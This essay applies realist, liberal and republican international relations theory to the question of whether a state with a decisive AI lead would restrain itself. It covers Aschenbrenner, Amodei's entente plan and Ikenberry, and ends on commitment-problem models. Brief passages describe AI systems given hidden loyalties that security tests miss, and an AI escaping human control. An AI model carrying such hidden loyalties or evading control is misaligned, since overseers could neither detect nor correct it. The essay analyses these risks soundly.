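*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) claims that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could check whether a country was keeping to an agreement not to build it. Current practice does not fit this claim well, because Anthropic sells Claude to ordinary customers and also uses it for a growing share of its AI research. The claim would be more convincing if the last stage of development took place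 in a closed government facility with its own enormous data centres.

Most writers in this tradition think that states become worse off as attack gains an advantage over defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges this with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is very strong, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack is very strong, because war is likely, but the worst outcomes lie in between. If the model is right, AI could do serious harm without giving attackers an overwhelming advantage, since even a move from strong defence to a rough balance could leave everyone worse off.

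In the most dangerous of Jervis's worlds, offensive and defensive realism predict similar behavior from a dominant power. Even a dominant state that wanted only safety would have a reason to disable its rivals' AI before they could use it, and those rivals could not tell its precautions from an attempt to control them.

### Why an unbalanced power acts freely

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that a state's policy stays constant under a constant threat but becomes "capricious" without one. The United States protected Western Europe steadily for over 40 years because its own security depended on it. But when Yugoslavia collapsed into genocidal war, the United States failed to respond until Senator Robert Dole made Bosnia an issue in a presidential election. Waltz also found little evidence that the United States had restrained itself over the previous century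 in Central America, where no other power could check it.

Waltz's prediction is weaker than Mearsheimer's. He thinks that a country's "internal impulses" prevail when it has no counterweight, and those impulses may be liberal. A dominant power might use its advantage to spread democracy or cure diseases. Weaker states would still have reason to worry, because the dominant power alone would decide what counted as help.

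Waltz similarly argues that powerful states create international institutions, which keep their original form only while they serve their creators' interests. The Bretton Woods system, for example, strongly affected how other countries ran their economies. It depended on a US promise to exchange dollars for gold, which President Nixon ended in 1971 when the system no longer suited the United States. Waltz also cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who studied cases from 350 years and found that strong states set the rules according to their own values, and that the rules then applied only to weak states.

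Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), which Snyder classes as offensive realism, gives rules a larger role. Gilpin argued that a dominant state sets the rules for trade, property and diplomacy mainly in its own interest, though others may also benefit. It expands until the costs of expanding further exceed the gains. Staying dominant then becomes more expensive, other countries grow faster, and the leader must find more resources, cut its commitments or fight its challenger before being overtaken. A leader in AI that followed this pattern would set the rules for who could buy advanced chips and which safety tests counted, and would write them to suit its own companies.

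In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro expects a single great power to fight mainly *minor powers*, which, unlike *major powers*, cannot deter it. During the Cold War, a minor power that one superpower threatened could often turn to the other. In a unipolar world it has nobody to turn to. Unsure what the great power wants, it may arm itself, which the great power is then likely to oppose. By Monteiro's count, the United States went to war far more often after 1989 than before.

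Monteiro thinks a unipolar power can try to change the world in its favour, defend the status quo, or withdraw, so unipolarity does not force it to be aggressive. He expects a new unipolar power to begin with one of the first two policies, because it inherits alliances and little stops it from remaking the system. It may withdraw later if its wars become too expensive. The same state can follow different policies in different regions.

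### Why realists disagree about AI policy

Some realists conclude that the United States should worry less about winning the AI race. In *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), published by the American think tank CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use defensive realism to argue for a grand strategy of restraint. They think nuclear deterrence already makes the United States secure, so a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to threaten American territory. They want the country to lead in AI, but mainly by investing at home in data, computing power and energy. They would also replace some soldiers with drones and welcome a Europe that defends itself.

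Lonergan and Jensen prefer less punitive policies, partly because the United States depends on other countries, and a government that uses trade restrictions as a weapon invites others to do the same. The United States needs chip-making skills from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths, both of which the AI industry needs.

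This would not be self-restraint, because they think coercion would gain the United States little and hurt it a good deal. Their conclusion also depends on nuclear deterrence surviving. If AI let China disarm the United States, the gap would matter by their own test.

Katzke and Futerman give the same advice more urgently. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. China and Russia would then have to see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer that nobody race, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

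Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. He argues for what he calls "AGI realism", the position that the United States must lead in superintelligence and use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. Critics of AGI realism replied in 2025 that the larger the lead the United States sought, the harder other states would work against it. They also doubted that supremacy would give the United States the control Aschenbrenner wants, since it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons even at the height of its power in the 1990s. If it also alienated its allies by keeping AI to itself, military threats might be its only remaining way to influence other states.

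The critics' argument is well supported for the period before anyone wins, when rivals can still react. Their evidence from the 1990s is less useful for predicting what would happen afterward, because the American lead then was much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner imagines.

### Whether survival still drives a state that nobody can threaten

Offensive realism holds that fear drives states to seek power. With most leads, a state that has no dangerous rivals now would still have reason to fear future ones. A follower could steal its best AI model or discover a better method, and an ally could become a competitor. Mearsheimer's argument applies here because a state that dominates now removes the risk of being too weak later. The argument implies that the leader would try to stop even friendly countries from catching up.

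The argument no longer holds if the advantage is decisive and permanent, because other states' intentions would then hardly matter. Monteiro accepts the same limit on his theory, which would not apply if one state could control the external behaviour of all the others. Structural realism can explain why a state would try hard to reach this position, but it offers little basis for predicting what the state would do once it was there.

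Hans Morgenthau, the best-known modern classical realist, believed that people have a natural urge to dominate others, and such an urge would persist even after a state had no rivals left. But human nature is much the same everywhere, while powerful governments have behaved very differently from one another, so this urge alone cannot explain how a dominant power behaves.

The leading state's rulers might also fear threats from inside their own territory. The Athenians told the Melians that leaving them independent would look like weakness to the empire's subjects. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. Rulers with that power might fear their own citizens and colleagues, and crush foreign countries that sheltered their opponents. This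 motive for coercion is plausible, but it depends on what kind of government the leading state has.

### Whether balancing could keep up with AI

Defensive realists' advice to stop short depends on other states reacting in time. Waltz concedes that he cannot predict from his theory when a new balance will form. Writing in 2000, he expected one against the United States to emerge slowly by ordinary standards but quickly by historical ones. Europe shows how slow the process can be. A plan for a European army collapsed in 1954, and European governments resolved to modernise their forces after the Gulf War of 1991 but had achieved little by the end of the decade. The political scientist William Wohlforth thinks that when one state is far enough ahead, balancing is so burdensome that others prefer to side with it.

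AI could make this worse by letting the leader match all other states combined much sooner. Suppose the leader has one unit of power and the others together have three. If the leader's power grows by 4% a year and the others' by 2%, the leader takes about 57 years to match them. If AI doubles the leader's power every year while the others' doubles every three years, it takes about 2.4 years, and some treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

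AI power may also be harder to combine than armies. Two armies can attack from two sides, but two models that are each six months behind do not add up to one that matches the leading model. Allies could pool their chips and researchers, but by Segal's figures all other countries combined had only a third as much AI computing power as the United States.

However, other states can resist the leader without matching it. To deter an attack, China needs only enough surviving missiles to retaliate, and Waltz thought that even its small arsenal of the 1990s would make an American president hesitate. States that control chip-making equipment or rare materials could withhold them, which takes much less time than building a rival AI industry. Other states could also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

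The most dangerous response from rivals would be an attack on the leader's AI programme. Katzke and Futerman think a state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack, because many officials would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might fail, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think clear signs of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would make an attack more likely.

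Very fast progress therefore weakens defensive realism's argument about coalitions more than its argument about individual rivals. A broad coalition might well form too late, but a single frightened nuclear power could act quickly. The leader would be in the most danger just before it became dominant. Promising to behave well might not help, since the leader could break the promise once it was dominant.

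### Realist predictions that could fail

These theories are useful only if some behaviour would count against them. For testing them, a lead counts as safe if the leading state's own officials expect it to last many years, and as fading if they expect a rival to catch up within a few.

| The leader's conduct towards | When its lead is safe | When its lead is fading | What would count against realism |
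|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | It takes cheap gains from states that cannot retaliate and is careful with those that can | It tightens its grip on technology, and sabotage or attack becomes more likely | It knowingly helps a dangerous rival to catch up |
| Allies | It charges more for protection and AI, and consults them less | It offers them better terms to keep them on its side | It is most generous when it needs them least |
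| Rules | It writes rules that bind others more than itself, and breaks those that become costly | It seeks rules that would freeze the present ranking | It obeys an important and costly rule although nobody could punish it |

A leading power that became milder as a rival was catching up would not refute realism if the rival had just gained the ability to retaliate, because deterrence would explain the change. A retreat from distant commitments would not refute it either, since Gilpin expected some declining powers to save money that way. Realists would find it much harder to explain why a leading power relaxed its controls on a rival that was about to overtake it and could not yet retaliate.

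Waltz's claim about capricious policy also implies that a leading state's foreign policy should change a good deal from one government to the next while it has no serious rival, and become steadier when one appears. If American AI policy towards allies stayed the same through several changes of president while no rival was close, Waltz would be wrong about this.

Testing Mearsheimer's theory against Waltz's would require a case in which a secure dominant state could permanently weaken a rival with few resources and little risk. Mearsheimer expects the state to do so, while Waltz would expect some states to decline because they already had enough power. Records of officials' discussions would have to show that they declined for this reason. If they declined because they thought the act illegal or wrong, that would be evidence against both theories.

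## Why liberal order theorists expect a dominant power to limit itself

Realists can easily explain why a dominant state would write rules for others, but they have more trouble explaining why it would write rules that also limit itself. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States, by far the strongest country in a world damaged by war, helped found the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations and NATO, and gave much weaker states a say in them. In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) asks why a country at the height of its power would do this.

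### Ikenberry's argument

The argument is about states that have just won a major war.

1. Victory gives one state a sudden windfall of power.
2. That state can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their disputes, or turn its position into an order that the others accept.
3. Its advantage will probably shrink as other countries recover, and ruling by threats and payments is expensive for as long as it goes on.
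4. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them, so they hesitate to tie themselves to it.
5. Binding institutions, such as alliances that decide things jointly, can calm both fears. The leader gives up some gains now, and in return the others commit themselves to rules it likes, which may outlast its dominance.
6. Democracies can make such commitments more believably than other governments can.
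7. A leading democracy that deals with other democracies therefore has good reason to limit its own power.

Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution. Under a constitution, the party that wins an election governs, but it can't jail its opponents or cancel the next vote, so the losers can accept losing. International institutions have a similar effect to the extent that they "limit the returns to power".

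Ikenberry calls this policy "strategic restraint". It is an investment by the leader and doesn't depend on kindness. It becomes self-restraint in the sense used here only if the leader keeps to the rules later, when it could break them safely and profitably. Ikenberry and Gilpin disagree about whether the rules that a hegemon writes in its own interest then constrain it.

Ikenberry also thinks that a bigger gap in power makes an institutional bargain easier to strike, because a very strong state can more easily give up gains now and very weak states badly want protection from it. A large lead in AI would therefore help the liberal case on this point.

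He compares three settlements.

| Settlement | What the leading state tried | What happened, and Ikenberry's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1815, after Napoleon | Britain wanted the great powers to consult each other and to guarantee each other's security | The guarantee failed because most of the governments were monarchies that could not bind themselves. Russian policy, for example, depended on the eccentric Tsar Alexander |
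| 1919 | President Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations | A bargain was within reach, but Wilson's stubbornness, missed opportunities and the allies' conflicting interests ruined it |
| 1945 | The United States built economic institutions and alliances in Europe and Asia | The order lasted among the industrial democracies, which could make believable commitments and faced a much stronger leader |

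Three cases are too few to settle much. In 1945 the gap in power was unusually large, the main Western states were democracies, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany. Any of these could explain the result. Ikenberry is also generous to his own theory when he explains 1919. Conditions were fairly good then, yet he blames the failure mostly on bad luck and bad judgement.

Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes the post-1945 order hard to judge, so he relies heavily on what happened afterwards. By his estimate, the United States in the 1990s led its nearest rival by more than any leading state had in three centuries. Yet neither Europe nor Japan formed a coalition against it, and NATO survived without its enemy. He also thinks Western institutions helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept a united Germany inside NATO, by making it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness.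 Russian leaders later complained bitterly about NATO's expansion, so they at least came to think this reassurance was worth little.

### Whether institutions ever bound the United States

Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect. He regarded NATO as an American tool for managing power against the Soviet Union. The political scientist Randall Schweller raised a similar objection in a 2001 review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*. He argued that institutions had not restrained the United States when important interests were at stake, and that the Soviet threat explained most of the West's unity.

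Realists, who doubt that a dominant power will limit itself, have plenty of evidence. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2003 it invaded Iraq without the Council's approval. Because it objected to rulings by the World Trade Organization, it later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeal body stopped working in December 2019.

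Two other episodes support Ikenberry better, though both are ambiguous. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against them, and Bush lifted them in December 2003. But the European Union was about to impose tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, so deterrence explains at least part of the decision. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO allies could object to bombing targets, and the United States largely put up with France's objections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies offered to help in Afghanistan, but the United States fought the opening campaign mostly outside NATO's command. It accepted limits in a war of moderate importance but avoided them in one it cared about far more, which is roughly what Schweller would expect.

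Ikenberry says that Washington tried to lock other states into the institutions while leaving itself as free as possible, and that orders can be more or less constitutional. He never claimed that the institutions bound Washington tightly. His better answer is that Europe and Japan had decades to find out whether American restraint was real, and they stayed in the order after 1991, although Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that the West would drift back into rivalry. But this also fits Wohlforth's explanation that the United States was too strong to balance against. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry further concedes that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States needed its allies less and had less reason to accept limits.

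Institutions seem to have made some American policies harder to carry out and given allies places to object, without stopping the United States from doing anything it badly wanted to do. A government with a decisive lead in AI would presumably have a strong desire to use it.

### What a hegemon and its followers get from an order

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains why states keep institutions that can't force them to do anything. Governments often fail to make deals that would benefit them all because negotiating is slow and each suspects the others of cheating. Institutions speed up negotiation and make cheating easier to detect. One of Keohane's examples is the International Energy Agency, whose members promise to hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of imports. Because members report their stocks, each can hold on to its own oil believing that the others are doing the same.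 A similar body for AI might collect reports of accidents, stolen models and dangerous test results.

Keohane asked how cooperation could continue after a hegemon declined. Ikenberry thinks institutions matter just as much at the start, when the hegemon is strongest and its followers are most afraid. He also thinks institutions become hard to leave because governments, companies and armies arrange their affairs around them.

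Other theorists stress *public goods*, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep because no country kept its markets open and lent to others in trouble, as Britain was no longer able to do so and the United States was unwilling.

A large state has more reason to provide such goods because it receives more of the benefit. Suppose a worldwide system for detecting engineered viruses costs $50 billion a year and prevents $200 billion of losses, with each country's savings proportional to the size of its economy. A country with 30% of the world economy would save $60 billion, so it would pay for the whole system alone. A country with 10% would save only $20 billion and would rather wait for somebody else to pay. If AI took the American share to 70%, as Davidson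 thinks possible, the United States would save $140 billion and have an even stronger reason to pay.

Gideon Rose's Council on Foreign Relations essay *After Hegemony*, which shares its title with Keohane's book, names providing public goods as one of five elements of American strategy since 1945. The others are leading a team of like-minded countries, avoiding war with great powers outside it, policing the seas and other commons, and keeping trade open. Rose credits the strategy with unprecedented peace among great powers but thinks Americans have tired of it. The 2025 US National Security Strategy also rejects the idea that the United States should hold up the whole world order. A hegemon that gains from providing a public good can still stop if its voters don't notice the gain or don't think they share in it.

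A leader in AI could provide a public good by repairing a flaw in free software that the whole world uses, which would make everyone safer. But much of what it could offer would not be a public good, because it could choose which countries receive it. For example, it can sell access to its best model to one country and refuse it to another.

### What a liberal order for AI would contain

Under Ikenberry's bargain, the leading state in the opening case would have to give its partners access to its AI and let them help make the rules for its most dangerous uses, such as attacks on foreign networks. It would also have to share the benefits, including medicines and economic growth, on terms good enough that its partners preferred staying to building a rival.

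Whether this arrangement was a liberal order or a form of domination would depend on where the AI ran and how the joint rules worked. If it ran only in American data centres, Washington could cut off the AI that a country's hospitals and tax offices relied on during a trade dispute, which would put the country under strong pressure to concede. If copies ran in the partners' own data centres, Washington would have given up that threat. Similarly, joint rules would restrain Washington only if they covered something it wanted to do and the partners could outvote it.

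The fullest proposal of this kind by a developer is the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
2. It uses the AI to achieve clear military superiority.
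3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy.
4. Its worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by accepting the same offer and giving up the competition.

Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the lead.

The sharing of benefits, the open invitation, and the idea that a country could join because it gained from joining are all liberal. The chip controls and the military superiority are ordinary power politics, and Mearsheimer would recommend both to any state that could manage them. The proposal also requires much more of followers than of the leader. Countries that want the benefits must support the coalition's strategy, but the essay sets out no comparable limits on what the coalition's strongest member may do. Ikenberry thinks such limits make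 weaker states willing to join.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some supporters privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and argues that it is against American interests regardless of its ethics. The magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of simplistically dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, goes further towards limiting democracies. According to The Decoder, its central demand is that they use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But the essay also supports using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which an autocracy is unlikely to see as restraint.

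### If the lead never faded

In Ikenberry's theory, a leading state invests in other states' consent because it expects its power to fade and because coercion takes a lot of resources. Advanced AI might change both conditions, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the case for seeking consent depends on them.

Suppose a leading state compares its gains from two strategies over 50 years. Exploiting other states brings it 10 units a year while its lead lasts and nothing afterwards, because nobody then wants to help it. Building an order brings 6 a year during the lead and 4 a year afterwards. If the lead lasts T years, exploitation brings 10T and the order brings 6T + 4(50 − T), or 200 + 2T. These totals are equal when T is 25, so the state should build the order only if it expects its lead to last less than 25 years.

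Now suppose holding other states down reduces the leader's gains by 3 a year. Exploitation then brings only 7T, and the break-even point moves to 40 years. If coercion reduces gains by 5 a year, the order is better even for a leader that stays ahead for all 50 years.

A permanent lead would remove a dominant power's motive to seek consent only if coercion also became very easy. Occupying a country has always required large numbers of soldiers, police and informers. If AI could read every message and drones could patrol every street, an occupier might need far fewer of them.

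Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme version, in which whoever governs the first project to build human-level AI decides what the AI obeys. If progress to superintelligence is then fast enough, the project could become a world government in practice. Its governing board would expect to stay dominant, so it would not need an order that outlasted its dominance.

The most common reply is that no such lead would last. A review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo discusses a recent book in which the foreign policy analyst Mark Leonard predicts that AI will become a commodity and erase the advantage of being first. The book's editor, Hal Brands, also thinks that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but the reviewer notes that Brands applies this to America's rivals, not to America. Expecting a lead to fade is reasonable for AI that companies sell to the public,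 but less reassuring if a state uses a short lead to stop the others from catching up.

A better reply is that the leader would not know how long its lead would last. In the example where coercion costs 3 a year, suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that the lead lasts all 50 years and a 30% chance that it lasts only five. Exploitation then brings 255.5 on average, and the order brings 273. Officials would need to be about 78% sure of a lasting lead before exploitation brought more on average. But if coercion were free, 44% would be enough, so uncertainty supports restraint only while coercion remains reasonably expensive.

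A government can also lose power while its country remains dominant. A president who expects the other party to win the next election might want rules that bind whoever controls the AI afterwards. This reason applies even if the country's lead is permanent, but only in countries where governments expect to lose elections.

### Whether democracies restrain themselves abroad

If Ikenberry is right about democracy, it matters a great deal which state leads. He thinks foreigners can trust a democracy more because they can watch it make decisions. Allied governments also get what he calls "voice opportunities", such as lobbying members of Congress, talking to officials in several departments and complaining to newspapers. And democracies tie themselves into overlapping agreements that are hard to undo, whereas a ruler who answers to nobody can easily go back on a promise.

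But elections also change policy. In 2015 the United States agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. In 2018 a new president left the agreement while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The Senate had never ratified it as a treaty, so Ikenberry could say that it was not very binding. An AI agreement might not be very binding either, since technology changes quickly and ratification takes a two-thirds majority.

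The best-known evidence in favour of democracies is the *democratic peace*, the finding that established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. Michael Doyle drew attention to it in 1983 and traced the idea to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Supporters say it happens because voters are hard to persuade to pay for a war, and because democracies are used to settling disputes through compromise. Sceptics point out that there were few democracies before 1945, and that most democracies since then were on the same side against the Soviet Union.

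Even if the finding that democracies rarely fight each other is correct, it gives limited comfort to countries facing a dominant democracy. Democracies fight other kinds of state quite often, so the finding gives China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia no reason to expect peace. It also covers only wars, and a democracy can do a good deal of harm to another democracy without starting one.

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 70 American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, of which 64 were secret. In Guatemala in 1954, for instance, the CIA helped to overthrow an elected president. The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 secret operations, and at least six of them aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government.

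These figures suggest that democratic checks mostly restrain actions that voters can see. Presidents presumably kept the operations secret because they expected the public, Congress or foreign governments to object. The figures don't refute the democratic peace, since hardly any of the operations became a war between democracies. They are also only partial evidence about a dominant power without rivals, because they come from a period of intense competition with the Soviet Union and O'Rourke attributes the operations mainly to security concerns.

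This is a serious problem with AI. An invasion requires a large army, a budget and usually a public debate, but a campaign that uses AI to break into a ministry's computers or flood an election with persuasive messages needs few people and is easy to deny. A democracy that led in AI could therefore do much more of its coercion covertly, and covert coercion has most often escaped democratic control.

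### An American or a Chinese lead

Many American supporters of racing to build advanced AI assume that a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Anders Corr argues that if AI has even a small chance of being as powerful as some people think, democracies must develop it first. Corr would closely involve Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips.

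In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a writer who is a citizen of neither country asks for the reasoning behind this assumption. The replies contain most of the arguments on both sides.

Those who prefer an American lead point to courts, a free press, independent organisations and elections. If AI disrupted most Americans' lives, voters could change the government within four years, before its decisions became permanent, whereas Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out. Several people cite the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the crackdown in Hong Kong as evidence of how the Communist Party treats people it controls. Others expect a Chinese project to hide its mistakes, as they think the government did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

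On the other side, one person thinks China would share the wealth from AI more equally than the United States would, because American productivity has risen for decades while ordinary wages have lagged. Another answers that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has spoken against "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry. A separate complaint is that Americans tend to believe they know what is good for everyone else. This resembles Waltz's worry that nobody can check a dominant power's good intentions.

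A more practical objection is that the choice may be between China following six to twelve months behind and three to six months behind, since nobody gets to choose between an American AI and a Chinese one. A policy that adds a few months to the American lead has to do enough good to justify the hostility it causes, even for someone who is certain that an American lead would be better.

A different argument that China would limit itself starts from the Party's fear of losing power. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the Party worries about someone, possibly an insider, using AI to usurp its authority. Shih cited Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, who said that China should not go all out on AI before it knows where the brakes are. Shih expects the Party to put people in ministries and companies who can stop an AI system,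 and he is almost certain that DeepSeek already has such people.

Some writers on LessWrong concluded in 2026 that such a government might be quicker than Washington to stop an AI that was escaping human control. Brian Tse of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI adds some evidence in *Chinese AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He describes tests that consumer AI products must pass before release and national standards that mention loss of control. China had also recently declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips when the United States allowed their sale.

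The argument has two weak points. First, Shih's example of a reason to shut down an AI is that it spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can remove it. Controls designed for censorship might not respond to a dangerous AI that produced no political content. Second, in a system that punishes people for bringing bad news, the engineer who first sees a problem has a strong reason not to report it.

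If the Chinese Communist Party were good at controlling its AI, it would not necessarily be gentle with other countries. It might be more dangerous to them, because its AI would follow orders. China and the United States differ less in their conduct abroad than at home. China rejected a 2016 international ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, much as the United States rejected the 1986 ruling on Nicaragua.

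The case for preferring an American lead therefore rests mainly on openness and on the chance to replace a bad government. These are substantial advantages, especially for allied democracies that can make themselves heard in Washington. A country the United States regards as hostile would benefit much less.

### Whether AI would weaken the checks themselves

The liberal argument depends on the leading democracy remaining a democracy once it has advanced AI. Until now, leaders of every kind have needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

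Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* explains how AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People running an AI project could give military robots secret loyalties that no security test detects and that become apparent only after the army has bought the robots. A few senior officials could also keep the best AI tools for strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves. The Decoder reports that Amodei similarly fears too few "fingers on the button".

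Democracy could also erode more slowly than in a coup. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the government so much surveillance power that nobody could resist it, or private groups with powerful AI might leave the government unable to govern. Davidson adds, in an interview with Selcuk Gultasli titled *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up with innovation at machine speed.

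Some current limits depend on unusual arrangements, such as a supplier's contract. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, told the magazine Persuasion that Anthropic's contract for classified military use of Claude included restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that kill without human involvement. Such a contract can be a useful check, but a government can change suppliers.

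Allies would lose influence too, because they rely on access to many people in Washington, including officials who can delay a decision and legislators who can block its funding. If a handful of people and their AI systems made foreign policy, an allied ambassador would have few people to lobby. The democracy premise therefore weakens as AI replaces the people whose consent a government now needs.

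### Divided power instead of goodwill

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney offers an older answer, which he calls republican in the sense of the Roman Republic and the American founders. He thinks people are safe only if they avoid both anarchy between states, which worries realists, and tyranny at home, which worries citizens. In his view, as weapons become more destructive, people must avoid both dangers over a larger area, which in the nuclear age is the whole world.

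Deudney calls the arrangement between anarchy and hierarchy *negarchy*, a structure in which the parts restrain each other and nobody is in overall command. *The Philadelphian system* (2009) describes his historical example, the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to conduct their own foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the central government had only a small army. This made it hard for any state to conquer another or for the president to conquer them all.

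Deudney and Singh apply republican thinking to AI, and would rely on divided power instead of a leading state's goodwill. In Ikenberry's account, the leading state keeps its power and promises to use it within limits. A republican arrangement would prevent that state from ever holding enough power to dominate on its own.

One possible design would give each of five governments a key to the largest AI systems and require any three to agree before any military use. Suppose each government, deciding independently, has a 30% chance of approving an abusive use and a 90% chance of approving a legitimate one. The abusive use would then go ahead 16% of the time and the legitimate use 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of an abusive use going ahead to 0.2%, but it would also block about 41% of legitimate uses.

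This would work only if the governments voted independently. If two of them always followed Washington, the United States would effectively control the system. The keys would also be useless if one country could copy the models and run them on its own chips. Since the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, it would have to put many of its chips where it couldn't simply take them back.

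Once it exists, divided power needs less trust than Ikenberry's bargain, but it is harder to create. A state about to become dominant would have to give up that chance early, while other states could still hold it to the agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy, failed. Even the American union broke down in 1861, when the southern states fought the federal government with the forces they had kept after joining.

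### Liberal and realist predictions compared

A self-interested dominant power may also treat useful allies well, so the most informative cases are those where it no longer needs its allies or where an old rule has begun to hurt it.

| Situation | What liberal order theorists expect | What realists expect |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is safe and allies are no longer needed | The leader still gives them a say, and access to AI that it can't easily withdraw | It charges them more and consults them less |
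| The lead is fading | Terms for allies change little, because the leader committed to them earlier | It offers better terms to keep allies on its side |
| A rule becomes costly to the leader | It usually obeys, and tries to change the rule by agreement | It breaks or rewrites the rule |
| A rival asks to join the order | It admits the rival on terms that bind both of them | It keeps the rival behind if it safely can |
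| The common enemy disappears | Cooperation among the members continues | Cooperation weakens |
| An autocracy leads instead of a democracy | Other states get much weaker assurances | Structural realists expect little difference |

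## Whether rivals could believe a promise of restraint

A leading state that intended to restrain itself would have to convince its rivals before it became dominant, while they could still attack it. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war with Russia soon because he expected the Russian army to be too strong for Germany within two or three years. Even a sincere promise from the tsar would not have helped much, since nothing would have made him or his successors keep it once the army was ready.

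Political scientists use the term *preventive war* for a war begun to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Some Americans proposed one against the Soviet Union in the 1940s. A country that expected the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI would have the same motive.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments about to fight would usually both be better off agreeing to the division the war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and has an incentive to bluff about it. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which a state cannot make a believable promise because it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that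 a large, fast shift in power can cause war in this way even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

Suppose two states dispute a gas field that brings in 1 unit a year for ten years. War costs each side 2 units and gives the winner the whole field. The leader will complete an AI advance after the first year. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 10% chance after the advance.

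- If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.
- If it waits, it can expect at most 1, which is all of the first year's revenue. A war after that would bring it 0.1 × 9 − 2, which is less than nothing, so the leader can keep everything else without fearing an attack.

The rival therefore attacks, although a deal would be better for both. The leader also expects only 3 units from a war, so it would gladly promise the rival 4 of the 10. But it would have to hand over at least 3 of those 4 after the advance, when it would no longer have a reason to do so.

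Real governments are less certain about the future. Suppose the rival would keep half of the later revenue, or 4.5 units, if the advance failed or the leader proved restrained. Let r be the chance that the advance comes and q the chance that the leader then shows restraint. Waiting is now worth

1 + 4.5(1 − r(1 − q))

where r(1 − q) is the chance that the leader gets its advance and exploits it. The rival has no reason to attack as long as it puts this chance at 5/9 (about 56%) or less.

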